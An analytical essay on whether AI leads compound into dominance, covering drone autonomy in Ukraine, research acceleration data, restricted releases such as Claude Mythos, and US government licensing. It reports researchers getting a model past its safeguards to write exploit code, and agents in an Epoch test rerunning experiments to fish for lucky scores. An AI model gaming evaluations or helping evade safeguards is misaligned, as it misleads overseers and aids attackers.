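Even so, adoption started small. By Bondar's account, Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, roughly one for every 200 of the nearly two million drones its industry made that year. In July 2025 the American-German company Auterion announced that it would send Ukraine 33,000 AI guidance kits by the end of the year under a Pentagon contract. That was far more than in 2024, but still a small fraction of the drones Ukraine was building. Ukraine's security service said some drones in its June 2025 raid on Russian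 bomber bases had switched to AI guidance along a planned route when they lost their signal.

Bondar found no fully autonomous weapons, which look for targets and decide to attack them on their own, in regular use. The guidance software isn't an AI agent in the sense used here either. It runs on a small, cheap chip and does one job, without making plans or using tools. The war in Ukraine is therefore evidence that armies will give up human control over part of an attack, which is a smaller step than trusting an agent to run a campaign.

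In 2025 both armies also made heavy use of drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which keeps a human pilot in control because jammers can't affect it. The cable adds weight, limits range and can snag, so it doesn't suit every mission, but its success shows that jamming did not force either army to make its drones autonomous.

Ukraine's automation of its drones was probably not racing in the strict sense. A Russian promise not to automate drones would have done little to change Ukraine's decision, because the software helped Ukraine hit more targets regardless of how Russian drones were guided. A Russian promise to stop jamming would have mattered much more. The security dilemma describes states that arm out of fear of what a rival might do, but Ukraine was already under attack.

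### What China says it wants

China's national plan of 2017 set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and its defence white paper of 2019 described warfare as moving towards "intelligentized" forms. In August 2025 the government set targets for smart devices, agents and similar applications to exceed 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

Chinese officials have also become more willing to discuss the dangers. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and then US president Joe Biden agreed that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?" It warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself,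 could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The same month, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system.

Warnings are easy to issue, and a country that is behind has an obvious interest in persuading the leading country to slow down. But *Qiushi* is mainly a journal for the party's own officials, so it would be an odd choice if the aim were only to influence foreigners. The essay is reasonable evidence that the leadership tolerates, and may share, the concern, but it doesn't show that Chinese companies or the Chinese army have slowed anything down.

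China's targets are mostly about using AI widely, and Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on being the first to build a superintelligence. In 2024, by contrast, a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach human-level general AI first, and Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If Rendall and colleagues are right, American efforts to stay ahead could start the race the United States fears by giving China a reason to join in. American officials, facing this security dilemma, might answer that they can't see inside China's laboratories and that a mistake could be irreversible.

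### Do commanders trust agents enough to hurry?

Armed forces may be too cautious for rivalry between states to have much effect on how they use AI. A commander is responsible for what happens in a unit, and has good reason to avoid a system that might behave differently in battle than it did in testing. Military buying is also slow. The US Defense Department vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top secret work, and it and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before anyone may use it in operations.

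Judges and government lawyers expressed the same distrust in court. At the appeals hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In California, government lawyers said that AI models were too large and opaque for the department to evaluate the way it evaluates hardware.

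The department responded to this unpredictability by replacing Claude with other black-box models rather than by using less AI, and it conceded to Lin's court that Claude was no riskier in itself than any of them. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes a fast-tracked migration to models tuned for military use. The department still missed its end-of-August deadline because Claude was part of so many systems, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a report from the South Korean outlet iNews24.

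Other parts of the government wanted Anthropic's newest model despite the ban. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, began deploying Claude Mythos in the spring, while the department was telling the courts it couldn't trust the company.

The objection about caution is more convincing for some uses than for others. An analyst who gets a bad summary from an agent can check it against the original reports, and a Ukrainian unit whose guidance software fails has lost a cheap drone that jamming might have stopped anyway. Commanders have little reason to delay uses like these, but they have good reason to be slow about letting agents direct an attack or handle a nuclear alert. Neither the Pentagon's dispute nor the war in Ukraine shows commanders letting agents do either. Hegseth's strategy puts officers under pressure to be less cautious, because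 an officer who delays a system over doubts about its reliability now has to explain why those doubts matter more than speed.

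## Whether a small lead grows into dominance

The leading AI companies have similarly capable models. In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the same score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. Another Anthropic model shared first place with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

Premise 3 is that the advantage grows and stays with a few. Even a small lead could grow in two ways. Better AI may help its developer build the next model sooner, and agents may let one company run a far larger business than people could manage.

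### What three months can be worth

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. In *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, argues that if AI greatly speeds up AI research, the same gap in months becomes a much larger gap in capability. A company a few months ahead might then have AI so much stronger than everyone else's that the rest of the world would need the company's own system to defend itself against that system.

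If capability doubles every D months and a rival is L months behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(L/D).

Time horizons now double about every 3.6 months. At that pace, a developer with a three-month lead has time horizons about 1.8 times as long as its rival's (2^(3/3.6)). If the doubling time were one month, the same lead would make them 8 times as long (2^3).

| Rival's lag | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 2 months | Doubling every month |
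|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 3 months | 1.8 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 8 | 64 |

The table holds the lag fixed at three months. We should expect this in the simplest case, where each company's speed depends only on how capable its own AI is, because the rival then passes through the same stages as the leader at the same speeds, three months later. So feedback doesn't by itself lengthen the lag, but it does increase the gap in capability that each month of lag represents.

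*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the same point about economies. Suppose an economy's size after time t is e^(t²), so that its growth rate keeps rising, and one country is a single unit of time ahead of another. The ratio between them is

e^((t+1)² − t²) = e^(2t+1),

which is about 20 when t is 1 and about 150 when t is 2. With ordinary exponential growth, e^t, the ratio would stay at about 2.7 forever.

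A lead also shrinks if progress slows. If capability doubled only once a year, a three-month lag would again mean only a 1.2-fold difference in capability. A leader that wants to dominate therefore has to use its advantage to gain something lasting while progress is fast.

The effect of a lead also depends on whether defence requires AI that is good relative to the attacker's or good in absolute terms. Once a defender's AI has found and fixed every flaw in a program, an attacker with AI eight times as capable gains nothing by searching the program for flaws. Weapons design may have no such ceiling, in which case a defender would have to keep up with the attacker.

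### Are agents already speeding up AI research?

OpenAI has published the most data on this. According to its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. Experiments per researcher had reached a record, although the company also had much more computing power than before. People still did nearly all the high-level planning and had to step in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

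OpenAI reported in November that the agents succeeded at 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, twice the rate in March. Success varied widely by task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the tasks that involved writing code to run finished models. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and expects those tasks to become the main limit on progress.

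These figures measure activity, and a company can run many more experiments without learning much more. METR investigated how quickly Anthropic's models were improving, with access to internal information. The models improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before, and METR attributed most of the continuing speed-up to AI doing research, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). The twofold estimate is uncertain, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check METR's conclusion because the public version leaves out its reasons for crediting AI and most of the evidence it found most informative.

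Cotra, who did not work on the investigation, calculates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if the estimate is right. Models improve because developers use more computing power and because they find better methods. Suppose each used to supply half of the progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to supply three times as much as before to double the total:

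0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.

Cotra allows for progress becoming two to three times faster. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally and computing power is fixed, progress is proportional to the square root of labour, so labour must rise four to nine times. She raises this to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

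Because the rate of progress depends on the square root of research labour, it is harder for a company to pull away through better agents alone. If agents multiply the leader's research labour by ten and a rival's by five, and both have the same computing power, the rival still improves its methods 71% as fast as the leader.

Agents working alone looked much less impressive in a test by Epoch AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training method, giving each 3,000 hours of AI chip time. Epoch compared the results with SDPO, a recent human invention that neither model had seen. In SDPO, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gains on a generous reading, and 15% once Epoch accounted for how much it slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.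 Both models reran almost identical experiments to get a lucky score, which Fable 5 described as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model).

Newer models that were probably trained on the SDPO paper also fell short. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the method from memory. Fable 5.1 tried the method but abandoned it after several failed experiments.

Epoch tested only one invention, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents already do research without people. It doesn't contradict METR's estimate, because an agent may save researchers a lot of time even if it can't invent a training method itself. For now the feedback depends on human researchers, who decide what is worth trying and have to check whether an agent's success is real.

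### Reading the speed-up differently

In November OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case text from OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast.

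Agents may be the cause, but gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, suggests another explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and a model from around March 2026 then combined two years of ordinary research. If so, the sharp fall came from OpenAI catching up on delayed work, and we shouldn't expect it to be self-reinforcing. The change might also come partly from the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the researcher Toby Ord raised this possibility, and that OpenAI acknowledges it tested the models on a small amount of text. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the change.

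The blogger nostalgebraist raises a similar doubt about Anthropic in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. On the Epoch index, OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Anthropic's rate doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning models a year later. Epoch AI also found that progress in capabilities sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, though one of its four measures showed no change.

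This history matters for premise 3 whichever explanation is right. OpenAI sped up first and dominated the index for a while, but Anthropic caught up and took the lead. If a lead in AI reliably produced a larger one, OpenAI should have kept pulling away. Instead, it doubled its speed and still lost the lead within about two years. Agents were much weaker in 2024, so this doesn't rule out stronger feedback now.

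Agents are probably speeding up AI research at both companies, but there is no good evidence yet that they help the leader more than its closest rivals.

### From better models to dominance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the idea of a decisive strategic advantage in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A company or state with the best model would still have to get through roughly the following steps to dominate all others.

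1. It keeps its lead long enough to use it, and keeps rivals from using the same models.
2. It turns the models' work into new technology, such as weapons or far better robots.
3. It builds that technology in large quantities.
4. It takes control of resources that others would need to catch up.
5. It defeats or deters any attempt to stop it, including by its own government.

Cotra thinks a company with exclusive access to a vast superintelligent workforce could plausibly come to threaten the US military. She says this depends on how fast AI improves, and each later step adds its own delay.

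Take the second step. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates how quickly technology advances with the formula

growth rate of technology = α × (C^0.7 × P^0.3)^0.75 × A^(−2.4).

C is thinking work, P is physical labour and equipment, A is the current level of technology, and α (alpha) is a constant. The last term slows progress as A rises, because ideas get harder to find. The paper uses the formula to argue that AI could bring a century's worth of progress in a decade, but we can also apply it to two rivals.

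Suppose the leader has eight times as much thinking work as its rival, the same physical resources, and no access to the rival's discoveries. At first its technology advances 8^(0.7 × 0.75), or about three, times as fast. Then its own success slows it down, because it has used up the easier ideas. If the eightfold advantage lasts, the gap in technology eventually settles at

8^(0.525/2.4) ≈ 1.6.

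A 60% lead in technology would make a country very rich, but countries with much larger leads have failed to dominate the world. The 60% figure is an average, though, and a country only slightly ahead overall could still win if it invented a weapon that nobody could resist.

The third step, building things, may shrink a lead further. In one of the paper's examples, automated factories build more factories, doubling their number about every 2.5 years. A three-month head start yields only 7% more factories (2^0.1 ≈ 1.07). The paper also considers robots that earn back their cost in six months. If the owner spent all the earnings on more robots, their number would double in that time, and a three-month head start would yield 41% more robots. A small lead becomes overwhelming only when growth approaches the paper's extreme case, based on biology, in which industry doubles in days or weeks, as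 fruit fly populations can. The paper presents growth that fast as uncertain.

These figures assume that the leader and follower grow at the same rate but start at different dates. A leader whose AI designs much better factories would also grow faster, and countries' growth rates may differ for other reasons. The paper suggests that authoritarian states might grow faster if they reinvest more of their output or care less about environmental rules.

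A leader that can't outgrow everyone else might still shut them out. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how a leader could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources before others see their value. The leader might buy up rare earth minerals, semiconductor materials and the best sites for power stations. It could also file huge numbers of patents, shape regulations in its own favour, or build solar farms on the high seas or in space, where the law on ownership is unclear.

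Most of these tactics work only if other people respect the claims. A company's contracts and patents have value only while courts enforce them, and a frightened government could cancel the patents or take back the land. The tactics are therefore more dangerous when used by a state, or by a company with a state's backing. Claims in space depend less on this respect, because a rival would need rockets to contest them.

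### Why agents might favour larger firms

A company can also become dominant by growing in the ordinary economy, without a sudden leap in capability. Economists since the 1930s have asked why one big firm doesn't produce everything, and part of their answer is that large organisations are hard to coordinate. Managers don't know everything their staff know, messages get lost, and some employees avoid work when nobody is watching.

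In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) argue that many of these obstacles apply to people but not necessarily to AI. Agents can pass information to one another almost instantly, and developers can try to train them not to shirk. Firms could then grow in three ways.

Scale is the most familiar way for a small lead to grow into dominance. As a firm's agents work, they produce data that can improve them, and the firm can copy each improvement to all its agents at once. A courier company with a million deliveries a day would learn about locked gates and wrong addresses faster than one with a thousand, and all its agents would have the benefit the next morning. Earlier research found diminishing returns when firms use extra data to make predictions. Hadfield and Koh suggest that agents may keep improving for longer, but they have no measurements of this.

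A firm expands its scope by entering other industries. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which firms can merge or split. As it gets cheaper to keep different skills within one firm, and as different markets come to need similar skills, the economy changes suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate in almost every market. Regulators might therefore see little change for years and then have very little time to respond. Agents that speed up research might also open new markets, which the firms that own the agents would reach first.

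Cheaper coordination doesn't always favour large firms, though. Firms do work in-house partly because it is costly to find suppliers, compare them and write contracts. Agents could do all of that too, so a small firm might buy in whatever it lacks. Whether firms get bigger depends on whether the costs of coordinating within a firm fall more than the costs of dealing with other firms. Hadfield and Koh also expect that agents that shop around on buyers' behalf could make markets more competitive. A large firm run by copies of one agent also has a new weakness, because the copies may all make the same mistake at once.

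Hadfield and Koh point out that even if a few very large firms emerge, they won't necessarily have market power, and that market power doesn't necessarily harm consumers. Five large firms that each operate in every industry could compete harder than fifty specialists that each have a niche to themselves.

### Who owns the computers

Amazon, Microsoft and Google control most of the world's AI computing capacity, and this will probably matter more as agents take over research. In the square-root model, a company with four times the computing power for experiments but the same number of researchers improves its methods only twice as fast. If agents do the research, the company can also run four times as many of them, and

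√(4 × 4) = 4.

Companies used to need to hire people as well as buy chips. When agents do the work, a company with more chips has both more labor and more computing power, so the diminishing returns that held back the leader in the earlier example disappear.

Owners can also quickly change what they use their computers for. In August, when OpenAI put new security restrictions on its Astra model, the number of chips assigned to certain Astra training work fell by 59.2% in a week. The company moved work on other models onto the freed chips, which offset about 85% of the drop. A cloud company that rents out its chips could in principle use them for its own research as soon as its contracts allowed.

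Two things currently keep this from being a route to dominance. The three owners compete with one another, so if one turns a developer away, the developer can try the others. They also earn money by renting chips to developers whose models compete with their own, and they would lose that income if they kept the chips for themselves. Both would matter less if one owner came to believe it was close to a decisive advantage.

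Data may be harder to rent than computers. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. All the data in this experiment was public, so anyone could have used it. But if data matters this much, a company with good private data, such as records of what its agents did and whether it worked, has an advantage that rivals can't get from published research.

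### The gateway to customers

Personal agents could give a company another source of market power. In *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (2026), George Colville presents a report by the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. Companies want their agents to become the one interface through which people shop, book travel, read news and deal with government services. A company that runs a dominant agent could charge merchants high commissions or favour its partners. It could also use what it knows about each user to set prices, and influence which political news people see.

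Google, Microsoft and Meta have a head start because they can tie agents to products people already use. The institute counts 29 Google products that Google's assistant can draw on and 18 Microsoft products that Microsoft's can. Someone whose email, calendar, documents and phone all come from Google has a good reason to choose Google's agent even if another is slightly better.

The market looks competitive so far. Six large companies have released personal agents since the middle of 2026, and Colville accepts that the dangers are smaller while users can easily switch. But he worries that switching will become harder over time. An agent that has spent two years learning a family's habits, passwords and allergies is a nuisance to replace, and most people will put up with a lot of bad behaviour before starting again with a new one.

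A company in this position would have a large share of its market and some political influence, but it would still be far from having concentrated control. Governments have a simple remedy, which is to require companies to let users take their data and settings to a competitor. Such rules would be harder to pass if voters got their news about them from the companies' own agents.

### How quickly rivals catch up

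The main reason to doubt that a lead will last is diffusion, the spread of a technology to those who don't have it. Researchers change jobs and publish their findings, and competitors learn from products on sale. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, scores about as well on cybersecurity as the top closed models did six or seven months earlier.

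Diffusion also makes it hard to charge high prices. Meta introduced Muse Ember in November 2026. It scored 36 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, compared with 44 for Meta's larger Muse Wonder and 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Ember costs about a fiftieth as much per task as Wonder. A company that tried to charge monopoly prices for the many jobs a 36-point model can do would soon lose its customers.

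This is a strong argument against lasting market power but a weaker one against a decisive strategic advantage. Cheap models limit prices because customers often need only a model that is good enough. Having the best model may matter much more in a military contest or one between hackers and defenders. Cotra's arithmetic also applies to followers. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, a delay of six or seven months leaves open-weight models behind by a factor of three to four. If it doubles every month, the same delay leaves them behind by a factor of 64 to 128. Diffusion would have to speed up along with research to keep the gap from growing.

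Advances might spread more slowly from the leader to its rivals. If the leader uses a model only internally, rivals can't learn from it as they could from one they can buy. Agents also can't take a job with a competitor, as many human researchers have. And Epoch's test suggests that knowing about an invention isn't enough to use it, since Fable 5.1 had apparently read about SDPO and still couldn't make it work.

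Theft could keep spreading AI capabilities to rivals even if leaders become more secretive. A state that fears being left behind has a strong reason to steal a model, and the stolen copy would match the original without further research. The state would still need chips to run it, and with a tenth of the leader's chips it could run only about a tenth as many copies.

### Measuring whether a lead is widening

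The most useful measurement would be the number of months each rival takes to match a score that one company's model has reached, which evaluators can record. If that lag grew from three months to five and then to eight, it would be the clearest sign of a runaway lead. If the lag stayed at three months while progress sped up, the gap in capability would still widen, as Cotra expects, so evaluators need to track both the lag and the speed of progress.

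Published scores can miss a widening lead because they cover only released models. Suppose the leader uses a new model internally for four months before releasing it, while its rival releases models as soon as they are ready. Their public models could then score the same even though the rival is four months behind. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss figures show a further gap between GPT-6.2, its newest public model, and an internal one.

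Loss might allow earlier comparisons. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposes that developers use perplexity, another way of expressing loss, to compare their models and set shared safety standards. He acknowledges that publishing the figures shows competitors where the company stands. Anthropic then published its own curve, which Jared Kaplan discusses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

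The losses of two companies' models are hard to compare because, as Mowshowitz points out, loss depends on the test data and on how a model splits text into pieces. An independent tester could solve much of this by giving every company's models the same secret text and calculating the loss per character. A more basic problem, as Kaplan stresses, is that loss leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Two companies' models could therefore have the same loss but very different capabilities.

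Investigations like METR's at Anthropic would give an earlier warning if several companies allowed them at the same time. If agents multiplied research labour by ten at one company and by three at the others, we would expect a gap between their models to open some months later. An investigator would also need to know how much computing power each company uses for research, since a company buying up chips may be about to pull ahead even if its current models are ordinary.

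To detect market power, regulators could watch how many people change their personal agent each year and whether those who leave can take their data with them. If a provider doubled its price, or its commission on purchases, and few customers left, that would show it had market power even if several rivals were still in business.

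## Who gets to use the most capable systems

Rivals catch up partly by buying, studying and copying what the leader sells, so a leader can slow them down by keeping its best model off the market. Premise 3 requires the advantage to stay with a few, and the most direct way for that to happen is exclusive access, where a few people can use AI capabilities that nobody else can. How much exclusive access matters depends on how far their model is ahead of the best one available to everyone else.

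Exclusive access usually begins with internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before or without public release. Some internal use is unavoidable because a developer has to test a model before selling it. It starts to affect the balance of power when staff use the model for work such as designing its successor while customers still have an older one.

### Why a developer might hold a model back

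A developer may keep its most capable model to itself for fear that customers would misuse it. It may be short of chips, so that running a large model for the public would cost more than the public would pay. It may want secrecy, because a rival with access to the model could find out how good it is and train a cheaper model on its answers. Or it may want to be the only company that can use the model to get better results in research, hacking or stock trading.

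If a company uses a model internally for four months before releasing it, outsiders can't easily tell why it waited. It may have been building safeguards, waiting for chips or getting ahead on the next model, and quite possibly all three. Asking the company doesn't help much, since safety is the reason it would most like to give. Even a delay purely for safety gives the company four months of exclusive use.

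The details of a restriction are better evidence of why a company imposed it. We'd expect a company worried about misuse to let outsiders test the model and accept limits on its own staff's use of it, and a company short of chips to sell access to a few customers at a high price. A secretive company would publish little, and one that wanted an advantage would refuse its competitors first.

### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

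Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but didn't make it generally available. It is a general-purpose model, but its coding skill makes it very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (Willison, 2026) reports that by the announcement the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic wanted defenders to fix such flaws before attackers had a similar model.

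Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners: the cloud companies Amazon, Google and Microsoft; the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and Apple, Cisco and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. In June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more, in over 15 countries. It chose organisations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). New partners also had to meet its security requirements.

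Anthropic set the criteria for access itself, and organisations it left out could not appeal to an outside body. The company expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need the most advanced tools. By that estimate, it had given access to perhaps one in a thousand of them.

The details mostly support the safety explanation. Anthropic gave the model to Google and Microsoft, which compete with it, and published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it wasn't selling commercially (*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*). Neither step fits a company seeking secrecy or an advantage over rivals. Willison, an independent developer, thought the restriction sounded necessary. InfoQ (2026) reports that others suspected marketing or wondered whether the model was worth its cost. Cost may well have been another reason for the restriction, since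 Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens (pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens, four to five times what OpenAI later charged for its flagship.

Partners used the model for defensive security, but Anthropic's own staff could also use it for AI research, so the restriction gave the company some advantage, whatever its motive.

The end of the restriction was just as hard to interpret. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a public version with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered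 no existing safeguards sufficient. The company had doubled the number of people working on the problem in the month before the launch, so it may simply have solved it. Outsiders couldn't tell whether it had, or whether it released the model because it wanted the revenue.

### The government takes a hand

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that told agencies to design a voluntary framework for early government access to "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking ability. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. The order does not create a mandatory licensing requirement.

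Ten days later the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they were. The letter announcing the order gave no details of the security concern behind it, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

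A report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had prompted the action. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the company's own tests, weaker models found the same flaws, and every model tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, wrote equivalent exploit code. If these results are right, the withdrawal kept very little from attackers, though the government may have known something it didn't tell the company.

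Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique over 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. It also promised to give government evaluators earlier access to its models and to provide computing power for their tests. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Until it lifted the controls on 30 June, the organisations it had approved were the only outside users of Anthropic's best model. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that his officials had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026).

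OpenAI had a similar but less dramatic experience. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners instead of the public. Two White House offices had asked for the limit, and Sam Altman told his staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer" (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release but hadn't expected this arrangement, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* objected to making it the long-term default, saying it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders.

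The flagship of that release, GPT-5.6 Sol, is also evidence that exclusive access can be brief. In early June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of Mythos Preview's class within six to twelve months. That same month, Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of exploiting software flaws, while producing about a third as much text.

### Voluntary review or licensing

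In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that the president now controls which standards a powerful model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. No single step created a licence, but a company that has just watched the government pull a competitor's product is unlikely to refuse a request. OpenAI waited to release GPT-5.6 broadly until the administration cleared it in July. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes the order as preapproval in practice. Lee (2026) argues in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that the GPT-5.6 case settled whether the government had been singling Anthropic out.

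"Licensing" seems a fair description of what happened in June and July. The Commerce Department used export controls to force the June withdrawal, and a company deciding whether to volunteer under the order has to consider that separate power too. The government says the framework is voluntary, as the order states, and OpenAI describes its own case the same way, Fortune (2026) reports. The order also couldn't lawfully have set up mandatory licensing, which would need authority from Congress, as Just Security explains. These are good arguments about the order, but they don't address the export controls.

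Licensing is not necessarily bad. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) faults the order for not making review mandatory, and Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe releases if a statute makes the process transparent and fair. The stronger complaint is about discretion without published rules. The White House finished its framework by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose what was in it or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, is suing for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

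Secrecy matters because whoever picks the trusted partners can give them exclusive access. Conner imagines an administration that lets the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, use a new model before an election, or that holds up one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. He offers no evidence that either has happened, and he accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But nobody outside the process can currently rule out such favouritism. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure and review by the courts.

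The secrecy may also give large companies an advantage over small ones. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the big developers had read the rules by September, but most open-source developers hadn't. This would matter less if the framework exempts lower-cost open models, as *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that it would.

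### Who decides inside a company

Unless a government intervenes, an AI company chooses who uses its best model, so it matters who controls the company. Under the share structure in Anthropic's filing to go public, dated 26 October 2026, public shareholders would have almost no say, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single share with 50.1% of the vote, so they can outvote all other shareholders combined.

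Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing that vote. They would then stand to gain less money from a reckless decision, but also to lose less from a bad one. Their control ends once the holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, although an amendment could change it.

Mark Zuckerberg has the final say at Meta because he holds nearly all of its shares that carry ten votes each. According to Meta's 2025 proxy statement, he held about 61% of the votes but owned only around 13% of the company. OpenAI's restructuring of October 2025 gave a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The foundation and the company had largely the same directors at the time, so it is hard to see one as a check on the other. Anthropic's trust looks more independent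 on paper, and the company's founders split their vote among seven people.

Executives usually decide who may run a model in a given week, and directors mostly learn about it from them. Even the board's power to dismiss an executive depends on other people's consent. When OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within a week.

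### Wide access and narrow access

Letting everyone use a dangerous model means criminals can use it too, but limiting it to a few people gives them power over everyone else. Publishing a model's weights gives the widest access, but Khawam (2026) stresses in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the developer then loses control of the model. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for all its customers in an evening, whereas nobody can switch off a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

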